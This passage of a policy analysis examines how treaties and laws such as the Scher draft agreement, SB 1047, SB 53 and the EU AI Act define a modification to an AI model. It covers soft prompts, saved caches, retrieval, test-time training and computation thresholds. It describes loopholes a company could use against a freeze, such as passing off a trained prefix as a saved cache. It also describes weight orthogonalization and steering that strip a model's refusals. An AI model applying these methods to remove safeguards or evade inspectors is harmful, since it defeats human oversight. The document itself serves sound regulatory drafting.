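A model uses computation every time it reads the examples in its prompt. Suppose a company puts 500 examples of 100 tokens each before every request to a model with a trillion weights. At two operations per weight per token, reading them takes about 10^17 FLOP. After 100,000 requests the total is 10^22 FLOP. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run at that level, but none of this computation would count as training.

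### Context as an implicit change to the weights

If examples in the input have the same effect as training, a lawyer might argue that a ban on training covers them. Some theoretical work appears to support this argument.

Attention is the part of each transformer layer that lets one token draw on earlier ones. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves that a simplified attention layer can produce the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input.

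A case with single numbers shows how. The examples are that 1 gives 2 and that 2 gives 4, and the question is what 3 gives. A training program could start with one weight, *w* = 0, and a learning rate of 0.4. One step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

*w* = 0.4 × (2×1 + 4×2) / 2 = 2

so the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer instead multiplies each example's answer by the product of that example's input and the question, then averages and scales the results:

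0.4 × (2×(1×3) + 4×(2×3)) / 2 = 6

The answer is the same, but the second calculation never produces a weight *w* that anyone could save.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small attention-only models on problems of this kind. The trained models either matched the construction or behaved very much like models fitted by gradient descent. But the proof concerns regression (fitting a formula to numbers) and omits the softmax, a normalizing step in standard attention. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

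Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a more general result that allows ordinary attention and any text. In each layer, attention passes a list of numbers to a weight matrix *W*. Let *a* be that list for the current token without the context, and *a + δ* the list with the context. The model then computes *W(a + δ)*. It would get the same result without the context if *W* changed by

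*ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / (aᵀa)*

This is the knowledge-editing formula with *a* as the subject and *W(a + δ)* as the new output. The simple version requires only that *a* is not zero. The full version also covers the running total that each layer adds to, and it requires changing a bias as well as the matrix.

If the matrix *W* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), *a* = (1, 1) and *δ* = (1, 0), then the result with the context is *W*(2, 1) = (5, 5). The formula gives a *ΔW* with rows (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so the changed matrix has rows (3, 2) and (1.5, 3.5). Multiplying it by (1, 1) also gives (5, 5).

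The same change may fail for another token. Suppose that attention passes on (1, −1) without the context and (1, 0) with it. The correct result is *W*(1, 0) = (2, 1), but the changed matrix gives (1, −2), the same result as the original matrix without the context. Each token needs its own *ΔW*. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single fixed change to the weights can reproduce a context exactly.

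They checked the equivalence in a 10-layer model trained on regression, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the theory to more positions, later layers and the normalization that real models use, again with tests on simple regression.

Dherin and colleagues call the change "implicit" because the computer never performs it. They also show that the changes from successive tokens can be written as steps of gradient descent, but note that any series of additions can be written that way. This part of the theory holds for every prompt, even in a model with random weights. A treaty that counted implicit updates as training would therefore cover every prompt, including simple questions such as what the capital of France is.

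Some evidence suggests that learning from context bears a closer resemblance to real training. In a small regression model, Dherin and colleagues compared the implicit weight changes from context with fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error at a similar rate and changed the weights in similar directions. Even if this held for frontier models, a drafter would have practical reasons to treat context and training differently.

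One reason is that the effect of a context ends when the software stops supplying it, whereas a changed weights file affects every later user. Making the effect last takes a further operation. For example, in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, with and without an instruction, recorded the difference in its activations, and calculated the single fixed change to the weights that best reproduced that difference. The table shows accuracy in percent.

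| Task | Instruction in the input | Changed weights, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translating French words | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translating Spanish words | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Recalling 32 invented pairs | 100 | 91 |

The conversion worked well for simple tasks but badly for capitals. Recall of the invented pairs also fell significantly when the questions were formatted differently from those used in the calculation. The method needs averages and least squares but no gradients. A definition based on new or changed weights would cover the conversion but not the original instruction.

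Prompts also spread more easily than weight changes. Anyone can publish a useful prompt and try it on another model, whereas a weight change works only on the model it was made for or a closely related one, and only for someone who can load it. Any customer can write a prompt, but converting it into a weight change requires someone who can read the activations and edit the weights. A custodian can therefore prevent outsiders from making lasting changes of this kind, but can't stop them from sharing prompts.

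### From optimized text to soft prompts

Software can also write the prompt. An optimizer proposes several versions of an instruction, tests each on a set of scored tasks, keeps the best and proposes new variations of them. This resembles a searched merge or an evolution strategy, but the result is text that a customer could have typed. An inspector who saw only the final prompt could not tell whether a person or a program had written it.

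Prompt tuning removes the restriction to words. A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a fixed table. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that need not match any entry in the table. The software places them before the vectors of the real input:

*H = [P; X]*

*X* holds one row for each token of the input and *P* one row for each added vector. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the method. The computer calculates gradients by backpropagation, as in ordinary fine-tuning, but updates only the added vectors:

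*P(new) = P − η × gradient of L with respect to P*

The weights *W* stay fixed throughout.

Soft prompts are small. If a model represents each token with 8,192 numbers, a soft prompt of 20 vectors contains

20 × 8,192 = 163,840

trained numbers. At two bytes each, they fill about 328 kilobytes. That is fewer numbers than the rank-16 adapter described earlier, which needed 262,144 for a single matrix. In a model with 70 billion weights, the soft prompt would add about 0.0002 percent.

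This small addition can be enough to teach a model a task. Lester and colleagues found that the gap between prompt tuning and full fine-tuning closed as models grew past billions of weights. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that the two methods become comparable at about 10 billion weights. It also reports that T5-11B, an older model with 11 billion weights, scored the same with 5 trained vectors as with 150. A size limit on soft prompts would therefore do little to limit their effect. These experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier models, but the trend gives no reason to expect the method to weaken as models grow.

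Prefix tuning adds trained vectors inside the layers as well. For every token, each layer computes a key, which helps determine how much later tokens draw on that token, and a value, which contains the information they take from it. A trained prefix supplies additional keys and values that don't come from any token in the text. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) trained a prefix with 0.1 percent as many parameters as GPT-2, an early language model, to turn tables into text. The prefix did about as well as full fine-tuning when both were trained on the full dataset, and better when data were scarce.

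A prefix needs many more numbers than a soft prompt of the same length. In a model with 80 layers and full-size keys and values of 8,192 numbers each, a 20-position prefix takes 20 × 80 × 2 × 8,192 numbers, or about 26 million. Many models use smaller keys and values, which reduces the total.

### Whether a soft prompt is part of the model

A company accused of violating a fine-tuning ban could argue that a soft prompt is input. It enters the model where words do, the weights file still matches the registered one, and the method's name includes "prompt". The company could also point to legal texts that exclude prompting from the definition of a modification.

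The case for treating the vectors as parameters is stronger. Training sets them, they stay fixed afterward, and every later user of the soft prompt gets the same ones. Afdideh and colleagues classify prompt learning as a partial update of the parameters. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) list prompt tuning and prefix tuning as forms of fine-tuning in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission. They put better prompting and worked examples among the techniques that don't modify the model.

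A ban on soft prompts would not restrict ordinary customers, who can only send text and so cannot submit a vector that matches no word. Using a soft prompt requires control of the inference code, and training one by backpropagation requires the weights or a service that runs the training.

The phrase "adds trained weights" may not settle whether the ban covers the vectors, because the company would dispute that they are weights. A drafter could refer to any trained numbers that the software supplies to the model, at the input or in a later layer. This wording would include soft prompts, prefixes and trained steering vectors, but exclude optimized text, whose tokens come from the model's ordinary vocabulary.

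### Saved caches

Operators often cache the keys and values for a long text so that the model does not have to process it again. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* reused a cache for its long sets of examples, and *AdapShot* is built around reusing caches. In the simplest case, reusing a cache gives the same output as processing the text again, apart from rounding.

A trained prefix consists of keys and values in the same format as a saved cache. A company could therefore evade the ban by training a prefix on thousands of examples, storing it among its ordinary caches and describing it as a saved document.

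An inspector could check the description by asking for the source text, running it through the registered model and comparing the result with the file. An ordinary cache will match closely, but probably no text would reproduce a trained one. A treaty could therefore permit saved caches if the operator keeps the source text. The check would need some tolerance for rounding, and more for caches the operator has compressed or assembled from parts.

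### Retrieval and stored memory

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the input. A hospital could use it to give a model current treatment guidelines without any training. Changing the documents changes the model's answers, even though *W* and the core computation stay the same.

The effect can be large because context and weights are alternative places to store information. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, formalize this. Let *I(k)* be the least information about a task that the weights must hold to reach a given error rate when the context has size *k*. For a longer context of size *m*, they prove that

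*I(m) ≤ I(k)*

This is because a model with the longer context can always ignore the extra part. The result shows that the weights can hold less, but they may not do so in practice.

Their experiments suggest that training does push models in this direction. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all were from the relevant subject. Models trained with a larger number of relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer.

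A developer that expected a freeze could train its last permitted model to depend heavily on supplied documents, then keep updating the documents after the freeze began. A rule that protected only the weights would protect less of such a model's behavior. The drawback for the developer is that training with long contexts can lower general performance. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the same amount of text, general scores on short tests peaked with a training context of about 2,048 tokens and declined with longer ones.

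Chatbot memory that stores notes as text works much like retrieval. The software saves a fact about the user, such as a food allergy, and adds it to later conversations. The European Law Institute has discussed whether such features make an AI system "adaptive" under EU law. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that these features change only the model's input, though they accept that the wider system may have adapted.

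A product with "memory" does not necessarily store text. Afdideh and colleagues list prefix tuning for individual users as a personalization method. A company could turn a user's past conversations into a trained prefix and load it whenever that user returns. The user might notice no difference from stored notes, but the company would be training the model on personal data and adding the result to it. Text notes also have the advantage that the user or an inspector can read and delete them individually.

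What a user supplies for one conversation also differs from what an operator keeps for everyone. Afdideh and colleagues treat a deployed product's standing instructions and document collections as lasting parts of a particular version, so updating them changes the system. A custodian could record its own standing instructions in the registered configuration. Requiring approval for every new document would be much harder to justify, because a news search or a medical reference has to stay current.

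### Weights that change during use

Some systems update their weights while people use them. In test-time training, the software makes a small training task from the current input, for example by hiding part of a document and having the model predict it. The software trains the model on this task for a few steps, produces the answer with the changed weights and then restores the original weights.

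An inspector who compared the weights before and after the request would find no difference, even though an altered model produced the answer. A ban on saving or releasing changed weights would not cover temporary changes like this, so the rule has to include them. The software can also fail to restore the original weights, which would expose the next customer to the previous customer's changes. Afdideh and colleagues therefore suggest that operators may have to show that their software restores the weights correctly.

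A broad definition of weights creates the opposite problem. Some attention layers accumulate the effect of the context in a matrix. Dherin and colleagues give the simplest version, in which every token adds the product of its value and its key:

*S = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ*

The layer then multiplies later inputs by *S*. If a treaty defined weights as any numbers that multiply the input, such a model would count as changing its weights with every word it processed. The treaty could avoid this by allowing any temporary calculation that the registered inference code already performs. Running such a layer would then be lawful. Test-time training would also be lawful if it were part of the registered configuration from the start, but adding it later would need permission.

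In continual learning, changes to the model persist. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a model on a user's laptop that fine-tunes itself on the user's habits. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish learning a fixed set of new tasks, which a developer can describe in advance, from learning without a known end, which may need closer monitoring.

Continual learning is hard to reconcile with a freeze, because after the first update the weights no longer match the registered version. EU law lets providers of some high-risk systems plan such learning in advance, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behavior, and they doubt anyone will develop one soon. This uncertainty also matters for safeguards, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally remove a model's refusals.

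Continual learning can also give customers influence over the weights. If the provider trains on their conversations, a group of them could deliberately shift the model's behavior. A custodian can prevent this by keeping user data out of any process that updates the protected model. It could still store memories as text, which does not change the weights.

### Whether a treaty could ban in-context learning

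Since examples can improve a model's performance, a strict freeze on capability might also try to restrict them. The usual objection is that this would ban ordinary use. That is correct for text that customers write themselves, because there is no clear line between giving a model information about a task and teaching it how to do the task. A lawyer who pastes 300 annotated contract clauses into a chatbot is supplying 300 examples. A programmer who opens a large project gives the model many functions along with their tests, which can serve as examples even if the programmer doesn't think of them that way.

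A limit on context length would be easier to enforce, since the custodian can count tokens, but it would not distinguish text that teaches the model a skill from text the model is only asked to read. Most of the translation gains came within the first 65,000 tokens, and many legitimate documents are longer than that, so a limit low enough to prevent the gains would also stop people from analyzing long reports. Users could still give the model short sets of examples.

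The objection doesn't apply to everything in a model's context. A custodian that put the same 500 examples before every customer's request would in effect be selling a specialized version of the model. A treaty could require permission for such standing text without restricting what customers write. It could also ban soft prompts and trained caches outright, and set a maximum input length in the registered configuration so that a custodian would need permission to extend it.

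These limits would make it harder for a custodian to turn a protected model into a new product, but they would not stop a customer from finding 128 good examples and getting a gain like Qwen3-14B's seven points in geometry. A ban meant to hold capability exactly constant would therefore fail unless it also ended general access to the model.

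## How laws and draft treaties define a modification

A drafter who wants to forbid a custodian's trained prefix but not a customer's 300 annotated contract clauses can look for wording in a draft treaty, two California bills, the EU's AI Act and several US federal bills. Most of these texts set rules for who must assess, document or report a model, rather than imposing a freeze. They define a modification by the process that produces it, its effect, the computation it takes or the part of the system it changes.

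### Defining a modification by its process

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits training runs, which it defines as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". It lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. The words "or other" extend the definition to evolution strategies and zeroth-order methods, which a ban on gradient updates could miss.

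The definition also treats parameters broadly, as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", and gives weights and biases only as examples. The two matrices of a LoRA adapter fit that description whether or not the developer merges them into the model's weights, because they determine how information passes through a layer. A trained steering vector arguably fits it too. The definition does not cover a company that only loads a finished adapter, because that company doesn't optimize any parameters.

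Operations without training are harder to place. To fall under the definition, a process must optimize the parameters, and it must do so by searching or learning. Averaging two models in fixed proportions does neither in the ordinary sense of the words. A lawyer for the treaty body could reply that an average is the solution to an optimization problem. The weighted average of two models is the set of weights *W* that makes

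*λ₁‖W − W₁‖² + λ₂‖W − W₂‖²*

as small as possible, where *‖ ‖²* is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose that one weight is 1.4 in the first model and 1.0 in the second. For their average, 1.2, the squared differences are 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 0.08. For 1.3 they are 0.01 and 0.09, or 0.10 in total, and every other value also gives more than 0.08. Orthogonalization has a similar property. Of all the matrices that write nothing in direction *d*, the edited matrix *W − ddᵀW* is the closest to the original.

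That argument covers "optimizes" but not "search/learning methods". For a fixed average or a direct projection, the computer evaluates a formula once, without trying alternatives or measuring an error. If someone first trains the direction *d*, that step optimizes a list of numbers, but the list is not yet part of the AI. The company would have the better case, so both operations would probably escape the draft's limits.

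The draft's definition would probably cover a merge whose proportions are chosen by search, because the process is a search for better parameters. One of the draft's examples, "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", comes close to describing it. Hyperparameters are settings that someone chooses before training, and the proportions of a merge play much the same role. A company could argue that a search over a dozen mixtures is not "large-scale", but the phrase belongs to a list of examples and doesn't limit the general definition.

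Suppose one company decides in advance to merge two models half and half, while another tests 100 mixtures and finds that half and half works best. They end up with identical weights, but under this distinction, oddly, only the second has carried out a training run. An inspector would need the project's records to tell the two cases apart.

The same distinction applies to quantization. Simple rounding is a fixed calculation, whereas GPTQ and AWQ use sample text in a way that looks more like a search. A ban that used this definition and had no threshold might therefore forbid the more careful methods and permit the cruder one.

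Putting a long set of examples in a prompt falls outside the definition because nobody optimizes any parameters. The draft separately defines "methods used to create frontier models", and this definition excludes methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model", with prompting as the example. A company might argue that this exclusion covers soft prompts. That argument would depend on whether the trained vectors specify how information propagates or are themselves the information. It is easier to defend the view that a trained prefix specifies how information propagates, because its keys and values act inside every layer. The status of a soft prompt is less certain because it enters the model where words do.

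The parties could close such gaps without a new treaty. The draft creates a Coalition Technical Body, which can propose changes to technical definitions. The United States and China could each veto any change.

### The list of approved techniques

Under the draft, a training run above the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the Coalition Technical Body keeps, so the rules for large runs do not depend on foreseeing every method. Before such a run begins, the government concerned must report it and provide all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility then check that the code uses only listed techniques. The run needs written approval, and inspectors from either country can withhold it or demand changes.

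Under the draft treaty's whitelist, a new technique is unlawful in large training runs until the agency approves it, whereas a list of banned methods would allow the technique until someone added it. The whitelist also helps enforce the draft's restrictions on research, because a novel method in somebody's training code would be evidence of forbidden research.

The list does not apply to smaller training runs, however. A company could use an unlisted technique to train a small adapter without telling anyone. A fixed merge or a projection probably isn't a training run, so it wouldn't need to be listed either. The whitelist therefore tightly restricts large projects to improve a model but does little about most of the operations that can weaken refusals. A freeze could use a whitelist without the size limit, provided that it covered every operation on a protected model and not only training.

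Another version of the agreement, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a training run in the same words (Article II) but has no whitelist. Under Article IV, a run that needs approval may go ahead if the treaty agency neither responds within 30 days nor asks for more time, so an unfamiliar technique could be allowed because nobody had examined it.

### Defining a modification by its effect

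California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, avoided the problem of naming methods by using a broad definition that is still useful to drafters. The June 2024 text, printed in *SB 1047* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), defines a post-training modification as "modifying the capabilities of a covered model by any means". The bill covered models above certain limits of training computation and cost. Its examples of modifications include fine-tuning, "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior" and "providing the model with access to tools or data".

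Under this wording, adapters, merges, orthogonalization, steering and soft prompts all count as modifications if they change what the model can do, regardless of their file format or whether they were made using gradients or a search. It also doesn't matter whether a company removes refusals by changing the weights, changing the inference code or switching off a filter.

If a ban used this definition, the phrase "access to tools or data" could make much ordinary use unlawful. A hospital that connects a model to its treatment guidelines gives it access to data, as does a lawyer who pastes in contract clauses. A company could argue that pasted text doesn't change the model's capabilities, but pasting in worked examples can improve its performance, which looks like a changed capability.

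The word "capabilities" may also make the definition too narrow for a ban that protects safeguards. A model that gives dangerous advice after training on insecure code has not obviously gained or lost a capability. An operator who accidentally lowers a model's refusal rate by quantizing it to save memory might deny "removing" any safeguard. The definition would cover these cases more clearly if it mentioned behavior as well as capabilities, and weakening safeguards as well as removing them.

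SB 1047 defined fine-tuning more narrowly, as adjusting the weights of a trained covered model by "exposing it to additional data". The bill used this definition to decide who was responsible for an altered copy. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with a very large amount of computation became the developer of a new covered model. A copy fine-tuned with less computation, or modified in some other way, was a "covered model derivative", and many of the original developer's duties extended to it. Orthogonalization doesn't expose the model to additional data, so the edited copy would have been a derivative no matter how much its behavior had changed. A merge of two companies' models could apparently have been a derivative of both.

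The committee also found a loophole for unmodified copies. An earlier version of the bill exempted derivative models from most requirements and counted unmodified copies as derivatives, no matter who owned them. A developer could therefore have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed the exemption for the copy. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. A treaty that protects registered models would also need to protect every copy, or a company could leave the registered file untouched and modify a copy.

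Later texts kept this structure. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, still counted model copies with post-training modifications as derivatives.

The EU's AI Act also looks at effects. Article 3(23), which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote, defines a "substantial modification" of an AI system already on the market or in service. Its conditions fit into one line:

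*substantial modification = U and (R or P)*

*U* means that the change was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", the check that a provider must complete before selling a high-risk system. *R* means that the change affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *P* means that the change alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

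None of these conditions depends on the method. Suppose a company has a system assessed for sorting emergency calls and later rewrites the system's standing instructions so that it also sets insurance prices. The company has changed only the text in the model's input, but *P* is true. Steering, orthogonalization or a change outside the model would count if it affected compliance. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. A system with a substantial modification counts as new and should undergo a fresh assessment.

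This definition would be hard to transfer to a freeze. It applies to high-risk systems, whereas frontier models are general-purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a general-purpose model has no intended purpose, so *P* has nothing to refer to. *R* gives little guidance because it amounts to checking whether the model still complies with the law. *U* would be a problem because a developer could describe its next three years of fine-tuning in advance and call all of it foreseen. A treaty that borrowed *U* would have to let someone other than the developer decide which planned changes to accept.

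### Defining a modification by its computation

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025 after the veto of SB 1047, defines a frontier model mainly by the computation used to train it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the main training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

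This rule stops developers from splitting a large project into smaller ones, but modifications that take little compute add almost nothing to the sum. Orthogonalizing every matrix of a model with a trillion weights takes about four operations per weight, or 4 × 10^12. Adding that to 10^26 increases it by four parts in 100 trillion.

The rule is also unclear about merges. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations, trains two specialists from it with 2 × 10^25 each, and averages the specialists. If the training of both specialists counts, the merged model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and exceeds the threshold, but if only one counts, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the model falls below it. The law refers to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model", which suits a model with one parent better than a model with two.

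The law does not define "material modifications". American courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the items before it. Since fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both forms of training, a court might decide that merging and orthogonalization are not "other material modifications". SB 1047 avoided that reading with the words "including, but not limited to".

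SB 53 mostly does not cover downstream developers. A frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough computation to pass the law's threshold. A company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computation does not meet this definition, even if the altered model is more dangerous than the original.

The law also requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, a phrase that does not depend on computation. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that includes how they determine when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A developer's criteria could include steering and merging, or mention only retraining. This makes the law flexible, but in a treaty it would let the party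 under inspection decide what counts as a violation.

The phrase also applies only to deployment, which means making the model available to a third party. A developer could alter a model for its own staff without publishing a report, although large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The difference between weights and code also matters in SB 53. Unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights is a reportable incident if it results in death or bodily injury. The law defines a weight as a number "adjusted through training" that helps turn inputs into outputs. An intruder who orthogonalized the stored matrices would therefore have modified the weights, while one who added the same projection to the inference code would not, although the model would behave identically. The developer would have to report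 catastrophic harm under another heading anyway, but for smaller injuries, whether it had to report the incident could depend on where the intruder made the edit.

From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year and recommend any changes. Among other things, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both are sensible tests for a treaty's definitions. A word such as "material" does badly on them, while the amount of computation does fairly well because a developer can estimate it before training and an inspector can compare it with records of chip use.

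The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), a federal bill, uses California's formula but replaces "material" with "substantial". It keeps the limit of 10^26 operations and counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification". Courts might require a larger change for "substantial" than for "material". The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) shortens the list to "any subsequent substantial modification", which could suggest that minor fine-tuning doesn't count. The bill's wording, however, treats fine-tuning as one kind of substantial modification.

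The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use a test that combines a modification's effect with an amount of computation. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This wording could cover removing refusals by any method, since a powerful model that no longer refuses may pose a much greater systemic risk.

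In practice, the European Commission relies on a simpler measure, the amount of computation used. Its *General FAQ* explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, when they use more than a third of the original model's training computation. The Commission intends this to leave most fine-tuning free of providers' duties. Orthogonalization, merging and steering would fall far below this threshold. The FAQ adds that each case still needs its own assessment, so the Commission could in principle act against a dangerous modification that uses little computation. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

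### Defining a modification by its location

Another approach is to distinguish changes to the model itself from changes to the system around it. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, Pacchiardi and colleagues classify fine-tuning, unlearning, pruning and quantization as changes to the model. They classify prompting, worked examples, tools, scaffolding and activation steering as techniques applied to the surrounding system. The study is external advice, and its editors warn against treating it as the Commission's position.

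Its treatment of steering is hard to defend on technical grounds. Pacchiardi and colleagues list steering as a way of sampling from a model, along with generating several answers and choosing one. But sampling only uses the scores the model has already computed for possible next tokens, whereas steering changes how the model computes those scores, as editing the weights does.

The study's list of fine-tuning methods makes the boundary harder to maintain. It includes BitFit, which trains only a model's biases. A trained constant would therefore be inside the model if a developer stored it as a bias but outside if they wrote it into the code, although the outputs would be the same. The list also includes prefix tuning, which supplies trained vectors to the model much as a trained steering vector does.

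The study's list of changes, which Pacchiardi and colleagues describe as incomplete, omits merging and orthogonalization. Neither fits their description of fine-tuning, which requires a training algorithm. Orthogonalization can suppress refusals without removing any knowledge, so it fits poorly with unlearning, a technique that removes information, though a regulator might group the two. Merging and orthogonalization are more naturally read as changes to the model itself, because both change its weights.

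The boundary between a model and the system around it causes less trouble in the EU than it would under a treaty that protected only models. The AI Act regulates systems as well as models, so a change outside the model, such as adding memory to a chatbot, may still come under the rules for systems.

### Duties, approvals and bans

These texts attach very different consequences to a modification, which helps explain their wording. SB 1047 could use the words "by any means" because it did not forbid modification. It would have required developers to guard against unsafe modifications, assess their models and report failures of the controls that limit modification. It would have prohibited using or releasing a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A later print, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, kept a prohibition on use and release,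 with exceptions for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law.

SB 53 is milder still. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency, with a maximum civil penalty of $1 million. Vague wording does limited harm when the usual consequence is having to publish a report. In the EU, someone whose modification exceeds the Commission's threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. If a treaty banned only modifications above that threshold, almost all the fine-tuning that people now do would remain lawful.

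The draft by Scher and colleagues is the exception because it prohibits training runs above its limits. It also presumes that unauthorized development beyond those limits aims at superintelligence, and coalition members may eventually respond with measures stronger than sanctions. Governments could therefore end up in a dispute over whether averaging "optimizes" a model, so a ban needs more exact wording than a reporting rule.

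The federal bills of late 2026 would give government more power over models than the California laws do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

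Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The effect of such a licensing system depends heavily on how it treats modified versions. If approval covered every version with the same name, a developer could get a cautious version approved and then make it less cautious by fine-tuning or steering. If every altered version needed new approval, the license would work much like a freeze with exceptions, and the regulator would need to define alteration as exactly as a treaty would.

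The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. The tests could therefore cover versions that only a company's staff use, which SB 53's reporting rule leaves out. The draft would also let a federal agency require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. A limit on capability growth could apply to merging, trained steering and new tools as well as fine-tuning, because it depends on the resulting capabilities. A limit on inputs such as computation would miss most merges. Neither limit would cover a modification that removes refusals without adding capabilities, so the safety standards and the evaluators' tests would have to cover it. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of the measures would take 18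 months to start.

The table shows whether each text's wording probably covers an operation. It ignores computation thresholds except in the column for the Commission's guidelines.

| Operation | Draft agreement | SB 1047 (June 2024) | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act (July 2026): counts toward the total | AI Act, Article 3(23) | Commission guidelines | Joint Research Centre study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
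| Full fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on effect | Only if very large | Yes |
| Training an adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on effect | Only if very large | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on effect | Only if very large | Yes |
| Merging in fixed proportions | Probably not | Yes | Unclear | Depends on effect | Unlikely | Not listed |
| Merging in searched proportions | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Depends on effect | Unlikely | Not listed |
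| Weight orthogonalization | Probably not | Yes | Unclear | Depends on effect | Unlikely | Not listed |
| Steering with a calculated vector | Probably not | Yes | Unclear | Depends on effect | Unlikely | No |
| Soft prompts | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Depends on effect | Unlikely | Yes |
| Long contexts | No | Unclear | No | Depends on effect | Unlikely | No |
| Main consequence | Approval or ban, depending on size | Developers' duties, and a ban on unreasonably risky use or release | Developers' duties | New assessment of the system | Documentation of the change | None (advice only) |

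## Measuring how much a model has changed

Most of the laws described so far count a modification only if it is large. A ban could also exempt small changes, but it would need a way to measure them. It could measure the computation used, the change in the weights or the change in behavior. Computation is a rough but usable measure for a ban on capability gains. For a ban that protects safeguards, no measure lets a company work out in advance that its change is small enough to be harmless.

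### Existing limits on computation

Some limits are a share of the original model's training computation, such as the one-third threshold in the European Commission's guidelines, while others are fixed amounts. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have counted as the developer of a new covered model.

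A US export rule of January 2025 combined both approaches. It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and it exempted models with published weights. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, if a company trained a published model further and kept the result private, the result was also exempt unless the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the computation used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If that open model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25.

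Nobody ever enforced this rule. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and removed the control on model weights. The exemption is therefore no longer law, but drafters can still use it as a precedent.

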